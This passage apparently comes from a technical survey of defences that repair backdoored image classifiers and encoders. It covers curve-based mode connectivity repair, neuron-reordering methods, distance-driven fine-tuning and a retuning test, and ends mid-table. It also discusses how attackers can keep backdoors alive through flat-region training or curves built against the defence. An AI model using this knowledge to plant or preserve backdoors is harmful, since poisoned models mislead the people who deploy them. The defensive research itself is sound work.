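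High curvature in the clean loss can stop fine-tuning from settling at the checkpoint, while high curvature in the backdoor loss means a smaller change in the weights is enough to break the backdoor. The studies agree that sharper minima make a backdoor easier to lose, but if Pham and colleagues are right about the flat regions they describe, a model can learn both clean and backdoor data without reaching a sharp minimum.

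However, some evidence suggests that flatness can weaken a backdoor. When Karim and colleagues poisoned a model under their strongest sharpness penalty, its attack success rate was 76%, compared with 100% without the penalty. But Pham and colleagues' flatter models mostly had rates near 100%, so any conflict between flatness and a working backdoor depends on how the model is trained.

### Rescaled weights

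Two networks can compute the same function and still differ greatly in sharpness. Consider a network with one hidden neuron,

f(x) = v·σ(wx),

which has to output 1 when x = 1. With squared error, λ_max at any exact solution is 2(v² + w²). The solution w = v = 1 gives 4, while w = 10 and v = 0.1 gives about 200. The outputs are identical for every x, since the two scale factors cancel.

Karim and colleagues' clean model and their BadNets model differed by a factor of 29. In this example, multiplying w by about 7.6 and dividing v by the same amount produces the same gap. Their models shared an architecture and dataset, so such a large mismatch in scale is less likely, but the eigenvalues alone can't rule it out.

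Raw sharpness is still the right measure for the step-size condition, because rescaling changes how gradient descent behaves. At a learning rate of 0.02, ηλ is 0.08 for the first solution and about 4 for the second. But raw sharpness is much less reliable for judging what a network has learned. Zhu and colleagues' method avoids this problem by scaling by weight size. Multiplying each weight's derivative by the weight's absolute value gives a sharpness of 4 for both solutions.

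Sharpness is harder to measure in large language models. *TuneAhead* (2026) reports that estimates of the Hessian's trace, the sum of its eigenvalues, are unstable and take too much computation in these models. It instead uses the average rise in loss after random changes to the weights. For small changes, that average is proportional to the trace, so it can miss a single sharp direction. In Karim and colleagues' BadNets model, the largest eigenvalue made up only 9% of the trace.

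*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* adds that flatness guarantees robustness only within a limited distance of the checkpoint, but that fine-tuning usually stays within that distance. If the same holds for the backdoor loss, a backdoor in a flat region should survive ordinary fine-tuning of a language model. Testing this would require measuring the backdoor loss around the checkpoint.

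## Repair along a trained curve between two models

In mode connectivity repair, the defender starts with two models of the same architecture, trains a curve between them along which the clean loss stays low, and takes a new model from a point on the curve. Zhao and colleagues proposed it for a user who has a small set of clean examples and two models that may both contain backdoors. Fine-tuning, whether plain or sharpness-aware, instead starts from one backdoored checkpoint and follows gradients of the clean loss.

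### A curve with one movable point

The method uses a quadratic Bézier curve, a smooth version of the bent path that Garipov and colleagues trained between image classifiers:

θ(t) = (1−t)²θ₀ + 2t(1−t)b + t²θ₁, for t between 0 and 1.

θ₀ and θ₁ are the weights of the two given models, and b, the bend, is a third full set of weights. The curve starts at θ₀, leans towards b without generally reaching it, and ends at θ₁. The three coefficients always add up to 1.

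| t | First model | Bend | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

At t = 0.1, the second model contributes only 1% directly. Its main influence is on where the bend ends up.

The endpoints stay fixed during training, and only b changes. The objective is the clean loss averaged over the curve:

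J(b) = average of L_clean(θ(t)), with t drawn uniformly from 0 to 1.

At each step, the defender picks a random t, builds the network θ(t), computes its loss on a batch of clean examples and updates b. By the chain rule, the gradient for the bend is

2t(1−t)·∇L_clean(θ(t)).

The factor 2t(1−t) is 0.5 at the midpoint and 0.18 at t = 0.1, so gradients of equal size move the bend most when they come from networks near the middle of the curve.

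In *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) start the bend at the average of the two endpoints, so the curve is initially a straight line. Between two independently trained networks, the clean loss is usually high in the middle of that line, so the bend receives large gradients from the start. If the endpoints share a loss basin, the clean loss is already low along the line, so the bend receives only small gradients.

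### Two backdoored endpoints

In the main experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained two networks on the same data, poisoned with the corner patch from their fine-tuning tests. They then trained a curve between the two networks for 100 epochs on clean images.

The attack success rate was close to zero along most of the curve, from about t = 0.1 to t = 0.9. Away from the ends, the networks also classified triggered images correctly about as often as clean ones. The table compares one point on each curve with 100 epochs of plain fine-tuning, in percent.

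| Network | Clean images | Clean accuracy: curve | Clean accuracy: fine-tuning | Attack success: curve | Attack success: fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 2,500 | 88 | 84 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 50 | 63 | 46 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 2,500 | 87 | 85 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 250 | 77 | 83 | 2.3 | 20 |
| SVHN, ResNet | 2,500 | 96 | 96 | 2.5 | 14 |
| SVHN, ResNet | 250 | 89 | 89 | 4.3 | 63 |
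| SVHN, VGG | 50 | 75 | 77 | 22 | 61 |

Plain fine-tuning was already enough on the CIFAR-10 VGG network, so the curve's only benefit there was higher clean accuracy. On SVHN, the curve removed most of a backdoor that fine-tuning left in place. With 250 images and the ResNet, it reduced the attack success rate to 4.3% at the same clean accuracy as fine-tuning. The curve was also limited when data was scarce, as the last row shows.

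The reported points are at t = 0.1 for the CIFAR-10 VGG network, 0.2 for both ResNets and 0.7 for the SVHN VGG network. A defender without the trigger can't measure attack success along the curve, so t is hard to choose in practice. The choice matters less when nearly the whole curve is free of the backdoor, as it was for this corner patch.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether any large change in the weights would remove the backdoor. They added random noise to the weights of the backdoored networks, with a standard deviation equal to the difference between the two endpoints. For the first CIFAR-10 VGG network, clean accuracy fell to 21%, but the attack success rate was still 97%. So the size of the change isn't enough to explain the repair.

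### Why a curve trained on clean data loses the backdoor

Zhao and colleagues explain the result through input gradients, which describe how a network's loss changes when the pixels change. For each image, they computed the cosine similarity s between the input gradients of a network on the curve and those of an endpoint, and converted it into a distance:

m = |s − 1|/2.

The distance is 0 when the gradients point in the same direction and 1 when they point in opposite directions. The distance was consistently smaller for clean images than for triggered ones, so networks on the curve resembled the endpoint models more closely on clean data.

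The comparison describes the repair better than it explains it, because any network that has stopped responding to a trigger will probably have different input gradients on triggered images, whatever caused the change.

The curve starts as a straight line between the two models, which suggests a more direct explanation. A blend halfway between two independently trained networks usually performs badly on the ordinary task, and its backdoor may be damaged too. Training the bend on clean data restores the ordinary task, but restoring the backdoor would not lower the loss on that data. If this is right, a loss barrier along the straight line helps the defender, because clean training then has to change many weights, including some that the backdoor needs.

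### A fine-tuned copy as the second endpoint

Few users have two independently trained models with the same architecture. For those with only one, Zhao and colleagues suggest fine-tuning it on clean data and connecting the original to the fine-tuned copy.

The one-model version of this repair trains a curve between a backdoored model and a fine-tuned copy of it. In a test on a CIFAR-10 VGG network, fine-tuning on 2,000 images for 100 epochs stopped the copy from responding to the trigger, so the backdoor was bound to disappear somewhere along the curve. With a curve trained on 250 images, it was gone by t = 0.25, but clean accuracy there was lower than the copy's, so the user would have done better to keep the copy. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the one-model version works when fine-tuning fails.

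There is good reason to expect that it won't. A model and its fine-tuned copy usually share a loss basin, so the straight line between them already has low clean loss. In the flat version of the earlier two-weight example, the backdoor works when v = 1 and is gone when v = 0. If fine-tuning leaves v at 1, both endpoints and the initial bend have v = 1. The clean loss has no slope along v, so training never moves the bend in that direction, and at every point on the curve

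v(t) = (1−t)² + 2t(1−t) + t² = 1.

If fine-tuning had lowered v to 0.9, the network at t = 0.4 would have v = 0.96, so using that network would undo part of the reduction.

Peng and colleagues found the same pattern in a real network. They poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 with the SSBA attack and trained a curve from the backdoored PreAct-ResNet18 to a slightly fine-tuned copy. The backdoor loss stayed low along the curve.

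They also tested the older method on VGG19 networks, with 5% of the training data poisoned and t = 0.4. The table orders the attacks by clean accuracy before repair, in percent.

| Attack | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 87.4 | 92.0 | 94.3 | 2.5 |
| Input-aware | 89.2 | 91.0 | 93.3 | 5.4 |
| LF | 89.3 | 90.2 | 96.3 | 1.0 |
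| BadNets | 91.2 | 90.4 | 93.9 | 55.2 |
| SSBA | 91.5 | 91.1 | 90.4 | 81.8 |
| LC | 91.8 | 91.1 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| SIG | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.2 | 99.9 |
| Blended | 92.2 | 91.3 | 99.4 | 96.6 |

The three models with the lowest clean accuracy gained accuracy and lost their backdoors. The other five lost a little accuracy and kept their backdoors, although the BadNets backdoor became weaker. Wei and colleagues' results for plain fine-tuning had a similar pattern, and both sets of results fit the flat-direction explanation.

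SIG and LC provide a closer comparison because the same attack can leave a model with more or less to relearn, depending on the poisoning rate. Both attacks put triggers only on images that already belong to the target class and leave the labels unchanged. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so poisoning 10% of the data puts a trigger on every image in the target class, and the network never sees an ordinary example of it. At that rate, Peng and colleagues' PreAct-ResNet18 with a SIG backdoor had a clean accuracy of 84.5%, and the older method reduced attack success from 97.4% to 1.3%. At 5% poisoning, clean accuracy was 93.3% and attack success stayed at about 95% after repair. For LC, the older method left attack success at 12.8% with 10% poisoning and 99.9% with 5%.

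Having a lot to relearn evidently isn't enough to remove every backdoor. The exceptions are especially common among backdoors made with Pham and colleagues' method for placing them in flatter regions. The older method raised the clean accuracy of one such BadNets model, trained on ImageNet100 (a 100-class subset of ImageNet), from 72.5% to 82.8%, but reduced its attack success rate only from 100% to 88.6%.

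### Other tests of the older method

Three other papers report tests of mode connectivity repair, with mixed results. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, used a small Wide ResNet and gave each defence clean data equal to 5% of the training set. Averaged over six attacks, the attack success rate was 99.0% before repair, 37.4% after plain fine-tuning and 25.6% after curve repair at t = 0.3. Clean accuracy was about 80% after either method.

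Curve repair beat fine-tuning on five of the six attacks. The exception was Blended, where the attack success rate was 64.3% after curve repair and 36.6% after fine-tuning. Li, Lyu and colleagues suggest that triggers with complicated noise make it harder to train a good curve. Curve repair worked much better with more clean data, and it removed nearly all the backdoors when given 20% of the training set.

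*Neural Attention Distillation* also proposes a competing repair method, which reduced the average attack success rate to 7.2% with the smaller clean set. The method first fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored model, then trains the original to match where the copy's internal activity is concentrated in each image. This matching gives the weights a gradient that the clean labels alone don't provide, and the method needs only one backdoored model.

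In *Few-Shot Backdoor Attacks on Visual Object Tracking* (2022), the curve method failed to repair a backdoored tracker, a program that follows an object through a video. The second endpoint was another backdoored tracker trained from different random weights, so the failure can't be explained by the second endpoint being a fine-tuned copy of the first. The experiment measured tracking precision, which is low on triggered videos while the attack works.

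| Clean data used for the curve | Precision on ordinary videos (%) | Precision on triggered videos (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.0 | 25.5 |
| 5% | 82.0 | 17.3 |
| 10% | 84.1 | 22.1 |

These values are for the midpoint of the curve, where the tracker still worked on ordinary videos and still lost the object when the trigger appeared. Using two independently trained endpoints therefore doesn't guarantee a repair, at least for this kind of model and attack.

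*Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* (2022) studies backdoors that dataset owners plant to protect their copyright. These backdoors resisted both the curve method and Li, Lyu and colleagues' method "to some extent". The paper suggests this is because both methods include a fine-tuning stage, and fine-tuning doesn't work on these watermarks.

### A reordered copy as the second endpoint

If a fine-tuned copy is too close to the original, the defender needs a more distant second endpoint. Peng and colleagues make one by reordering the neurons of a copy. The copy still computes the same function, including the backdoor, but the reordering can put a large loss barrier between it and the original, which is the defender's aim here.

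Their method, Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity, works as follows:

1. Copy the backdoored model and reorder the copy's neurons so that its features differ as much as possible from the original's.
2. Fit a Bézier curve between the original and the reordered copy on clean data, and take the network at t = 0.4.
3. Reorder that network's neurons to match the original as closely as possible.
4. Fit a second curve from the original to the realigned network, and again take the network at t = 0.4.
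5. Fine-tune the result slightly and use it as the starting model for the next round. For ordinary classifiers, they recommend three rounds.

For the first step, let x be the activations of one layer on a clean example. The method looks for the permutation P that maximizes the sum of ‖x − Px‖² over all the clean examples. Reordering a list of numbers doesn't change its length as a vector, so

‖x − Px‖² = 2‖x‖² − 2x·Px.

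Maximizing the distance therefore means minimizing the overlap x·Px, which puts each neuron in the place of one that behaves as differently as possible. Suppose a layer has four neurons whose activations on a single example are 4, 3, 1 and 0. Reversing their order gives the largest squared distance, 16 + 4 + 4 + 16 = 40. With many neurons and examples, the Hungarian algorithm, a standard assignment procedure, finds the best matching from the correlations between neurons.

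Along the first curve, the backdoor loss rises sharply, but the clean loss rises too. The second stage is meant to recover clean accuracy. The network from the first curve is aligned with the original, so a second curve between them can keep the clean loss lower. For the SSBA model, the backdoor loss still rose gradually along this curve from the original towards the other end.

The second curve also leads back to the backdoored model, whose coefficient is 0.36 at t = 0.4. This may be one reason a single round didn't remove the SSBA backdoor and the attack success rate fell over successive rounds. The number of rounds needed also depended on the attack. Removing all the backdoors took three rounds when 1% of the data was poisoned, but fewer were enough for some backdoors when 10% was poisoned.

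Three rounds require training six curves for 200 epochs each, or 1,200 epochs in all. If the clean set is 5% of the training set, this equals about 60 passes through the full training data. Peng and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 models for 100 epochs, so the repair processes more than half as many examples, counting repeats, as the original training.

### What the theorem compares

Peng and colleagues support the method with a theorem about the average loss on a curve. They first rewrite the curve as a straight line plus a deviation:

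θ(t) = (1−t)θ_A + tθ_B + 2t(1−t)d,

where d is the bend minus the average of the two endpoints. The theorem compares two curves that start at the same model A. One ends at B and the other at C. It assumes that the activation function and the loss are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that their outputs change by at most a fixed multiple of any change in their inputs. The three trained models must fit the data well, and there are three further conditions:

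- In every layer, A's features are at least as close to B's as they are to C's on the dataset in question.
- B and C have weights of equal overall size in each layer.
- The deviations d of the two curves also have equal overall size in each layer.

Then there are upper bounds U_AB and U_AC on the average losses along the two curves such that

U_AB ≤ U_AC.

The proof follows the features through the network one layer at a time. For a single input x, the triangle inequality limits how far the first layer's output at θ(t) can be from its output at A:

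distance ≤ t·‖x_B − x_A‖ + 2t(1−t)·‖d₁‖·‖x‖,

where x_A and x_B are the first-layer outputs of the two endpoints, and d₁ is the first layer's part of the deviation. A larger feature difference between the endpoints gives a larger bound. Each further layer multiplies and adds terms of the same kind, and the last step turns the result into a bound on the loss.

A corollary applies this to a model B with three neuron orders. The bound is lowest when B is aligned with A, the same or higher when B keeps its own order, and the same or higher again when B is reordered to maximize the distance. The second condition holds automatically because permuting neurons doesn't change the size of the weights. The third condition, that the deviation has the same size for each curve, is an extra assumption, because each curve's bend is trained separately and nothing in the training keeps the sizes equal.

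More importantly, the theorem compares upper bounds on the loss, not the losses themselves. A curve with an average loss of 0.2 and a bound of 3 has a higher bound but a lower loss than a curve with an average loss of 0.5 and a bound of 1. Read literally, the theorem's conclusion is easy to satisfy, since one can always pick a larger U_AC. The useful content is in the particular bounds that the proof constructs, and it is unknown how close these are to the real losses. Peng and colleagues say in their abstract that they prove the method amplifies the loss on poisoned samples, which is more than the theorem establishes.

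The bounds also treat clean and triggered inputs alike. Both bounds rise when the copy is reordered and fall when it is realigned. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the ordinary task should recover while the backdoor doesn't, so that difference has to come from training the curves only on clean data.

### Results on image classifiers

The experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem. The table shows attack success and clean accuracy, in percent, for PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. 5% of the training data was poisoned, and the clean data amounted to 5% of the training set. "Flat-region" marks backdoors made with Pham and colleagues' method.

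| Attack | Attack success before | Older curve method | Sharpness-aware fine-tuning | Two-stage method | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 88.7 | 7.6 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 92.6 | 89.2 |
| SSBA | 94.9 | 92.1 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 93.3 | 89.4 |
| LF | 98.0 | 97.3 | 7.4 | 3.8 | 93.4 | 88.5 |
| Blended | 99.61 | 99.01 | 29.59 | 10.53 | 93.7 | 90.1 |
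| LC | 98.3 | 99.9 | 57.2 | 2.4 | 93.3 | 90.0 |
| Flat-region BadNets | 93.48 | 91.82 | 60.03 | 1.12 | 90.8 | 91.0 |
| Flat-region Blended | 97.7 | 99.6 | 77.9 | 8.9 | 91.7 | 90.5 |
| Narcissus | 90.9 | 86.6 | 27.9 | 14.5 | 93.7 | 91.4 |

The older method worked only against BadNets. The two-stage method brought every attack's success rate below 15%, the threshold Peng and colleagues set for a successful defence. That threshold is generous, since a backdoor that works on one image in seven, or even one in ten, could still be useful to an attacker.

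The flat-region results are the most informative for the geometric account. Sharpness-aware fine-tuning needs the clean loss to have steep directions near the checkpoint, and in a flat region it left the BadNets backdoor working on 60% of triggered images. A reordered copy is far from the original even in a flat region, which may be why the two-stage method succeeded. The two-stage method also worked on VGG19 and Inception-v3, where the highest remaining attack success rate was 9.1%.

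Clean accuracy usually fell by two to five points in the table, but it fell further on ImageNet100. With 1% of the data poisoned by the Blended attack, the two-stage method reduced attack success from 98.0% to 6.4%, but clean accuracy fell from 84.90% to 75.88%. The older method kept clean accuracy at 85.0% and left attack success at 97.6%.

A defender who can't tell whether a model contains a backdoor may repair a clean one. On clean models, the two-stage method lowered accuracy from 93.1% to 91.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 84.3% to 81.4% on ImageNet100. The older method lowered accuracy about as much on these models, although it had lowered it very little on backdoored ones. Peng and colleagues don't explain the difference.

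Some competing methods also did well. In the table's setting, shared adversarial unlearning cut the Blended attack's success rate to 7.7%, lower than the two-stage method did. But its effect on clean accuracy was erratic. For BadNets with 1% of the data poisoned, it reduced clean accuracy from 93% to 65%, while the two-stage method kept it at 91%.

### Encoders trained without labels

Many repair methods need labelled examples, but a curve can be trained with the same loss as the original model, even if that loss needs no labels. Peng and colleagues trained such curves to repair image encoders, which turn pictures into lists of features for other programs to use. They tested encoders trained with SimCLR, which uses altered views of unlabelled images, and CLIP, which trains a model to match images with captions.

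The BadEncoder attack trains the encoder so that images with the trigger get features similar to those of a target class. A classifier built on those features then inherits the backdoor. The SimCLR results below use a simple classifier trained on the encoder's features. The CLIP results are zero-shot, meaning the model classifies images by comparing them with text, without further training. All values are percentages.

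| Encoder and test dataset | Attack success before | Older method | Two-stage method | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR (CIFAR-10), STL10 | 99.7 | 7.9 | 4.4 | 76.7 | 71.1 |
| SimCLR (CIFAR-10), SVHN | 98.7 | 65.6 | 10.3 | 63.1 | 64.1 |
| SimCLR (ImageNet), SVHN | 99.2 | 34.2 | 3.6 | 72.6 | 66.4 |
| CLIP, STL10 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0.9 | 94.1 | 90.3 |
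| CLIP, Pascal VOC | 99.9 | 99.1 | 1.5 | 71.2 | 75.1 |
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 | 99.4 | 99.1 | 1.3 | 70.0 | 41.6 |

For these encoders, Peng and colleagues used two rounds and t = 0.25. The older method removed some of the SimCLR backdoors but had almost no effect on CLIP. The two-stage method greatly reduced attack success in every case, although the repaired CLIP model lost 28 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10.

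Peng and colleagues trained the CLIP curves on MS-COCO, a set of about 120,000 captioned images, because CLIP's original training data isn't public. They suggest that MS-COCO's images are more like those in Pascal VOC, where accuracy rose, than those in CIFAR-10, and that the model forgot features it needed for CIFAR-10. So the clean data has to cover the abilities the defender wants to keep. For a general-purpose model, that takes much more than a few thousand labelled photographs.

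### Attackers who expect a curve

Zhao and colleagues tested an attacker who knows that the defender will train a curve. The attacker trains two backdoored models and a curve between them on poisoned data, adjusting the endpoints as well, until the backdoor works along the whole curve. The attacker releases only the endpoints, and the defender fits a new curve to them on clean data.

This attack narrowed the range of repaired networks to roughly t = 0.25 to t = 0.75 but didn't defeat the method. With 2,500 clean images, the network at t = 0.27 had 90% clean accuracy and 3.8% attack success. Plain fine-tuning did nearly as well, with 88% and 4.1%, so the test gives little evidence about how the method handles backdoors that fine-tuning can't remove.

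Peng and colleagues adapted the idea to their own method by having the attacker train a backdoored curve between a model and its reordered copy, then release one endpoint. Against eight attacks modified in this way on CIFAR-10, the two-stage method left attack success between 1.6% and 7.3%. The modified Blended attack was easier to remove than the original, with 7.3% attack success remaining compared with 10.5%.

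Plots of the BadNets version suggest why the attack failed. The attacker's curve stayed where the backdoor loss was low, but the defender's curve passed through a region where it was much higher. The attacker can't force the defender to use the same curve, because several reorderings can maximize the feature distance and the defender trains only on clean data.

Each group designed the attack on its own defence, and both attacks target the curve. An attacker could instead try to make the backdoor depend on the same features as the ordinary task, so that rebuilding those features for the task also rebuilds the backdoor. Narcissus, which optimizes its trigger against a trained model and keeps the original labels, had the highest remaining attack success rate in the CIFAR-10 comparison. No independent group appears to have published a test of the two-stage method yet.

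## Repair by driving the weights away from the backdoored checkpoint

Curve repair uses a second model to move the weights away from the backdoored checkpoint. A defender can also change the fine-tuning objective so that gradient training moves them away. Three methods do this, and they need different data.

| Method | What pushes the weights away | Data needed besides clean examples |
|---|---|---|
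| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | A reward for high loss on the line back to the checkpoint | Examples that contain the cue |
| Distance-Driven Detoxification | A reward for distance from the checkpoint | None |
| Path-Aware Minimization | Gradients computed at a point nearer the checkpoint | Triggered examples reconstructed from the model |

### A barrier on the line back to the start

Lubana and colleagues designed connectivity-based fine-tuning for the models that had learned a planted cue. If their conjecture about missing connections is right, training that puts a loss barrier between a model and its starting weights should also change how the model classifies images.

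Let θ_C be the starting weights, D_NC a small set of images without the cue, and D_C the original training data, which includes the cue. With K classes, the objective is

L = L_clean + L_barrier + L_inv/K.

L_clean is the usual loss on D_NC. The barrier term is

L_barrier = average over t of |1 − L(γ(t); D_C)|, with γ(t) = (1−t)θ + tθ_C.

At each step, training picks a random point (1−t)θ + tθ₀ on the line between the current weights θ and the starting weights θ₀, and pulls the loss on D_C at that point towards 1. Without this target, training could raise the loss forever, because cross-entropy has no upper limit. t follows a bell curve centred on ½ and cut off at 0 and 1, which favours points near the middle of the line. Since θ₀ stays fixed, the gradient for θ is (1−t) times the gradient at the sampled point.

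The invariance term compares the features that the network computes just before its classifier:

L_inv = sum over classes k of ‖m_k(D_C) − m_k(D_NC)‖²,

where m_k is the average feature vector for class k. Minimizing this term makes images with and without the cue look alike to the classifier, at least on average. Because the term compares only averages, the defender doesn't need two versions of the same picture.

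Training took 20 epochs and used 2,500 images without the cue. On CIFAR-10, where 90% of the original training images contained the cue, accuracy on randomized images was 13.1% after this training, close to chance, compared with 90.7% after fine-tuning at a small learning rate. The table shows percentage accuracy for the full method and for versions with one term removed.

| Version | Cue absent | Cue present | Cue randomized | Image randomized |
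|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 67.9 | 72.5 | 68.1 | 13.1 |
| No barrier term | 67.8 | 89.6 | 65.1 | 20.5 |
| No invariance term | 65.8 | 64.8 | 65.0 | 10.3 |

Either term was enough to remove most of the reliance on the cue here. On Dominoes, however, removing the invariance term left accuracy at 66.0% without the cue but 21.2% with it, so the network had learned to avoid the class that the cue pointed to. The invariance term prevented this backwards use of the cue, which also creates a barrier.

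The method was less successful on CIFAR-100. With 90% cue images, the repaired network scored 28.5% without the cue and 72.9% with it, so it still relied heavily on the cue. Its image-randomized score was 46.0%, worse than the 30.9% from small-rate fine-tuning. Lubana and colleagues describe the repaired features as "completely invariant" to the cue, which roughly fits the CIFAR-10 results but not the CIFAR-100 results. Removing the barrier term raised the image-randomized score to 82.2%, while removing the invariance term left it almost unchanged at 45.6%.

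The barrier term also acts on the new model directly, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of a barrier. When t is close to 0, the sampled network is almost the same as the new model, and the term raises the new model's loss on images with the cue. About 22% of the draws fall in the quarter of the line nearest the new model. Part of the benefit may therefore come from ordinary training against the cue.

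A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't compute these terms, because they require a set of triggered images. The whole poisoned training set would help only a little. If 5% of it is poisoned, the clean images dominate both terms, and training could create the barrier by disrupting the ordinary task halfway along the line. The backdoor could then survive at the new endpoint, as it does in a reordered copy.

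### Distance with a cap on the clean loss

Wei and colleagues propose Distance-Driven Detoxification, which needs only clean examples. They had found that moving past the fine-tuned model weakened the backdoor at little cost in clean loss, so they made distance the goal:

maximize d(θ, θ_init) subject to L_clean(θ) ≤ ε.

Enforcing the cap exactly would take too much computation, so they turn it into a penalty:

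minimize −d(θ_s, θ_init,s) + λ·max(0, L_clean(θ) − ε).

The subscript s marks the layers in which the method measures distance. The first term rewards distance from the starting weights. The second term is zero when the clean loss is at most ε. Above ε, it rises in proportion to the excess, at a rate set by λ.

In the main experiments, ε was 0.1 and λ was 10. Each misclassified image has a cross-entropy loss of at least ln 2, about 0.69, so a model that keeps its average clean loss within the cap ε gets at least about 86% of the defender's clean images right. Below the cap, the model can move farther from the backdoored checkpoint without being penalized for the rise in clean loss.

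Measuring distance over the whole network would reward large changes in every layer. With only a few clean images, the network could fit those images while losing features it needs for other images. Wei and colleagues therefore measure distance only in the linear layers, which in PreAct-ResNet18 means the final classifier. The other layers can still change, but the objective doesn't reward those changes for being large.

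They fix the norm of the selected weights because a model could otherwise gain distance by scaling them. Doubling a classifier's weights takes it far from its starting point but hardly affects its predictions, since the score for every class doubles too. After each gradient step, the method projects the selected weights back to the permitted norm. If W₀ and W are the selected weights before and after training, both with norm R, and φ is the angle between them, then

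d² = ‖W − W₀‖² = 2R²(1 − cos φ).

The distance can now grow only if the weights change direction, and it can't exceed 2R. As the classifier changes direction, the earlier layers have to learn features that suit it, using clean images alone. This may be why the backdoor stops working, since nothing in the training adjusts the features of triggered images to the new classifier.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for seven attacks, with 10% of the training data poisoned and clean data equal to 5% of the training set. All values are percentages.

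| Method | Average clean accuracy | Average attack success | Highest attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.0 | 96.9 | 99.9 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 92.1 | 38.9 | 96.1 |
| Sharpness-aware fine-tuning | 92.5 | 3.9 | 11.6 |
| Shared adversarial unlearning | 89.9 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Distance-Driven Detoxification | 91.9 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

Of nine defences, the distance method had the lowest attack success rate on four of the seven attacks. In tests with three attacks, it kept attack success below 3% even with clean data equal to 1% of the training set, although clean accuracy for the BadNets model fell from 90.8% to 88.6%. It worked almost as well with 2,500 synthetic images as with real ones. When Wei and colleagues varied the share of poisoned data from 1% to 50%, attack success never exceeded 2.1%.

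They also tested an attacker who puts the backdoored model in a flat region by training it with sharpness-aware minimization. The table shows attack success, in percent, at the strongest setting. The WaNet results come from an earlier version of the paper by Wei and colleagues.

| Attack | Plain fine-tuning | Sharpness-aware fine-tuning | Distance-Driven Detoxification |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 71.2 | 54.8 | 1.2 |
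| Blended | 82.2 | 91.9 | 2.7 |
| WaNet | 21.4 | 18.9 | 1.5 |

Flatness does less to protect the backdoor here because the reward for distance, unlike sharpness-aware fine-tuning, doesn't depend on the slope of the loss.

The results depend more on λ than on ε. The table gives percentages for different values of λ, with averages over BadNets, Blended and WaNet.

| λ | Average clean accuracy | Average attack success | Attack success for Blended |
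|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 92.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 92.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 92.4 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| 40 | 92.5 | 9.4 | 23.4 |

A defender who tunes λ by clean accuracy alone would choose λ = 40, the setting that leaves the most of the backdoor in place. Raising ε from 0 to 0.5 lowered average attack success from 0.8% to 0.2% and clean accuracy from 92.3% to 91.9%. Even at ε = 0, where any clean loss is penalized, the reward for distance from the backdoored weights was enough to remove most of the backdoor.

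In the earlier version of the paper, Wei and colleagues report that calculating the distance adds little computation to plain fine-tuning, and that their method ran faster than most of the other defences.

### Testing how quickly a backdoor returns

A low attack success rate straight after repair doesn't prove the backdoor is gone, so Min and colleagues use a retuning test to look for what is left. They train a purified model for five epochs on a small dataset that is almost entirely clean but includes a few triggered images with the attacker's label, then measure the attack success rate again.

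For CIFAR-10, the dataset has 1,000 images, of which five have triggers for BadNets, one for Blended, ten for SSBA and two for LC. Min and colleagues also retune a clean model that never had a backdoor, to see how much of the attack it learns from the same examples. They use few triggered images because using ten for BadNets instead of five would noticeably raise the clean model's attack success rate.

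Two leading repair methods did poorly. After adversarial neuron pruning, which removes neurons it links to the backdoor, the backdoor regained about 82% attack success on average across settings. After feature shift tuning, a modified form of fine-tuning, it regained about 85%. The table shows averages over the four attacks for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training data poisoned.

| Model | Attack success before retuning (%) | Attack success after retuning (%) |
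|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Exact purification | 1.34 | 2.22 |
| Path-Aware Minimization | 2.24 | 4.55 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 1.5 | 83.9 |
| Sharpness-aware fine-tuning | 3.0 | 87.3 |
| Repair with reconstructed triggers | 1.5 | 92.1 |
| Feature shift tuning | 0.7 | 93.9 |

A model repaired with feature shift tuning looks as good as one that never had a backdoor, but after retuning it has the highest attack success rate in the table.

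### Gradients from nearer the checkpoint

Min and colleagues designed Path-Aware Minimization to pass this test. The defender first uses an existing method to reconstruct likely triggers from the backdoored model, adds them to clean images and keeps the correct labels. Each training step then has four parts:

1. Find the direction from the current weights θ back to the backdoored checkpoint θ_init.
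2. Move a distance ρ in that direction, to θ̃ = θ + ρ(θ_init − θ)/‖θ_init − θ‖.
3. Compute the gradient at θ̃ on a mixture of clean images and images with reconstructed triggers.
4. Return to θ and apply that gradient there.

The loss is therefore

average of ℓ(f_θ̃(x), y), over both kinds of image.

Sharpness-aware fine-tuning also computes its gradient at shifted weights, but here the shift always points towards the backdoored checkpoint.

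Suppose a single weight v controls a backdoor. It starts at 1, and the backdoor works whenever v is above 0.5. Training on triggered images with correct labels lowers v, but only until it is just below 0.5, where the model already classifies those images correctly. A tiny increase would then restore the backdoor. With ρ = 0.3, the method computes its gradient at v + 0.3, so training keeps lowering v until it is about 0.2. Retuning would then have to raise v by about 0.3 to restore the backdoor.

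Experiments with the Blended attack show the effect of a larger shift. All results are percentages.

| ρ | Clean accuracy before retuning | Attack success before retuning | Attack success after retuning |
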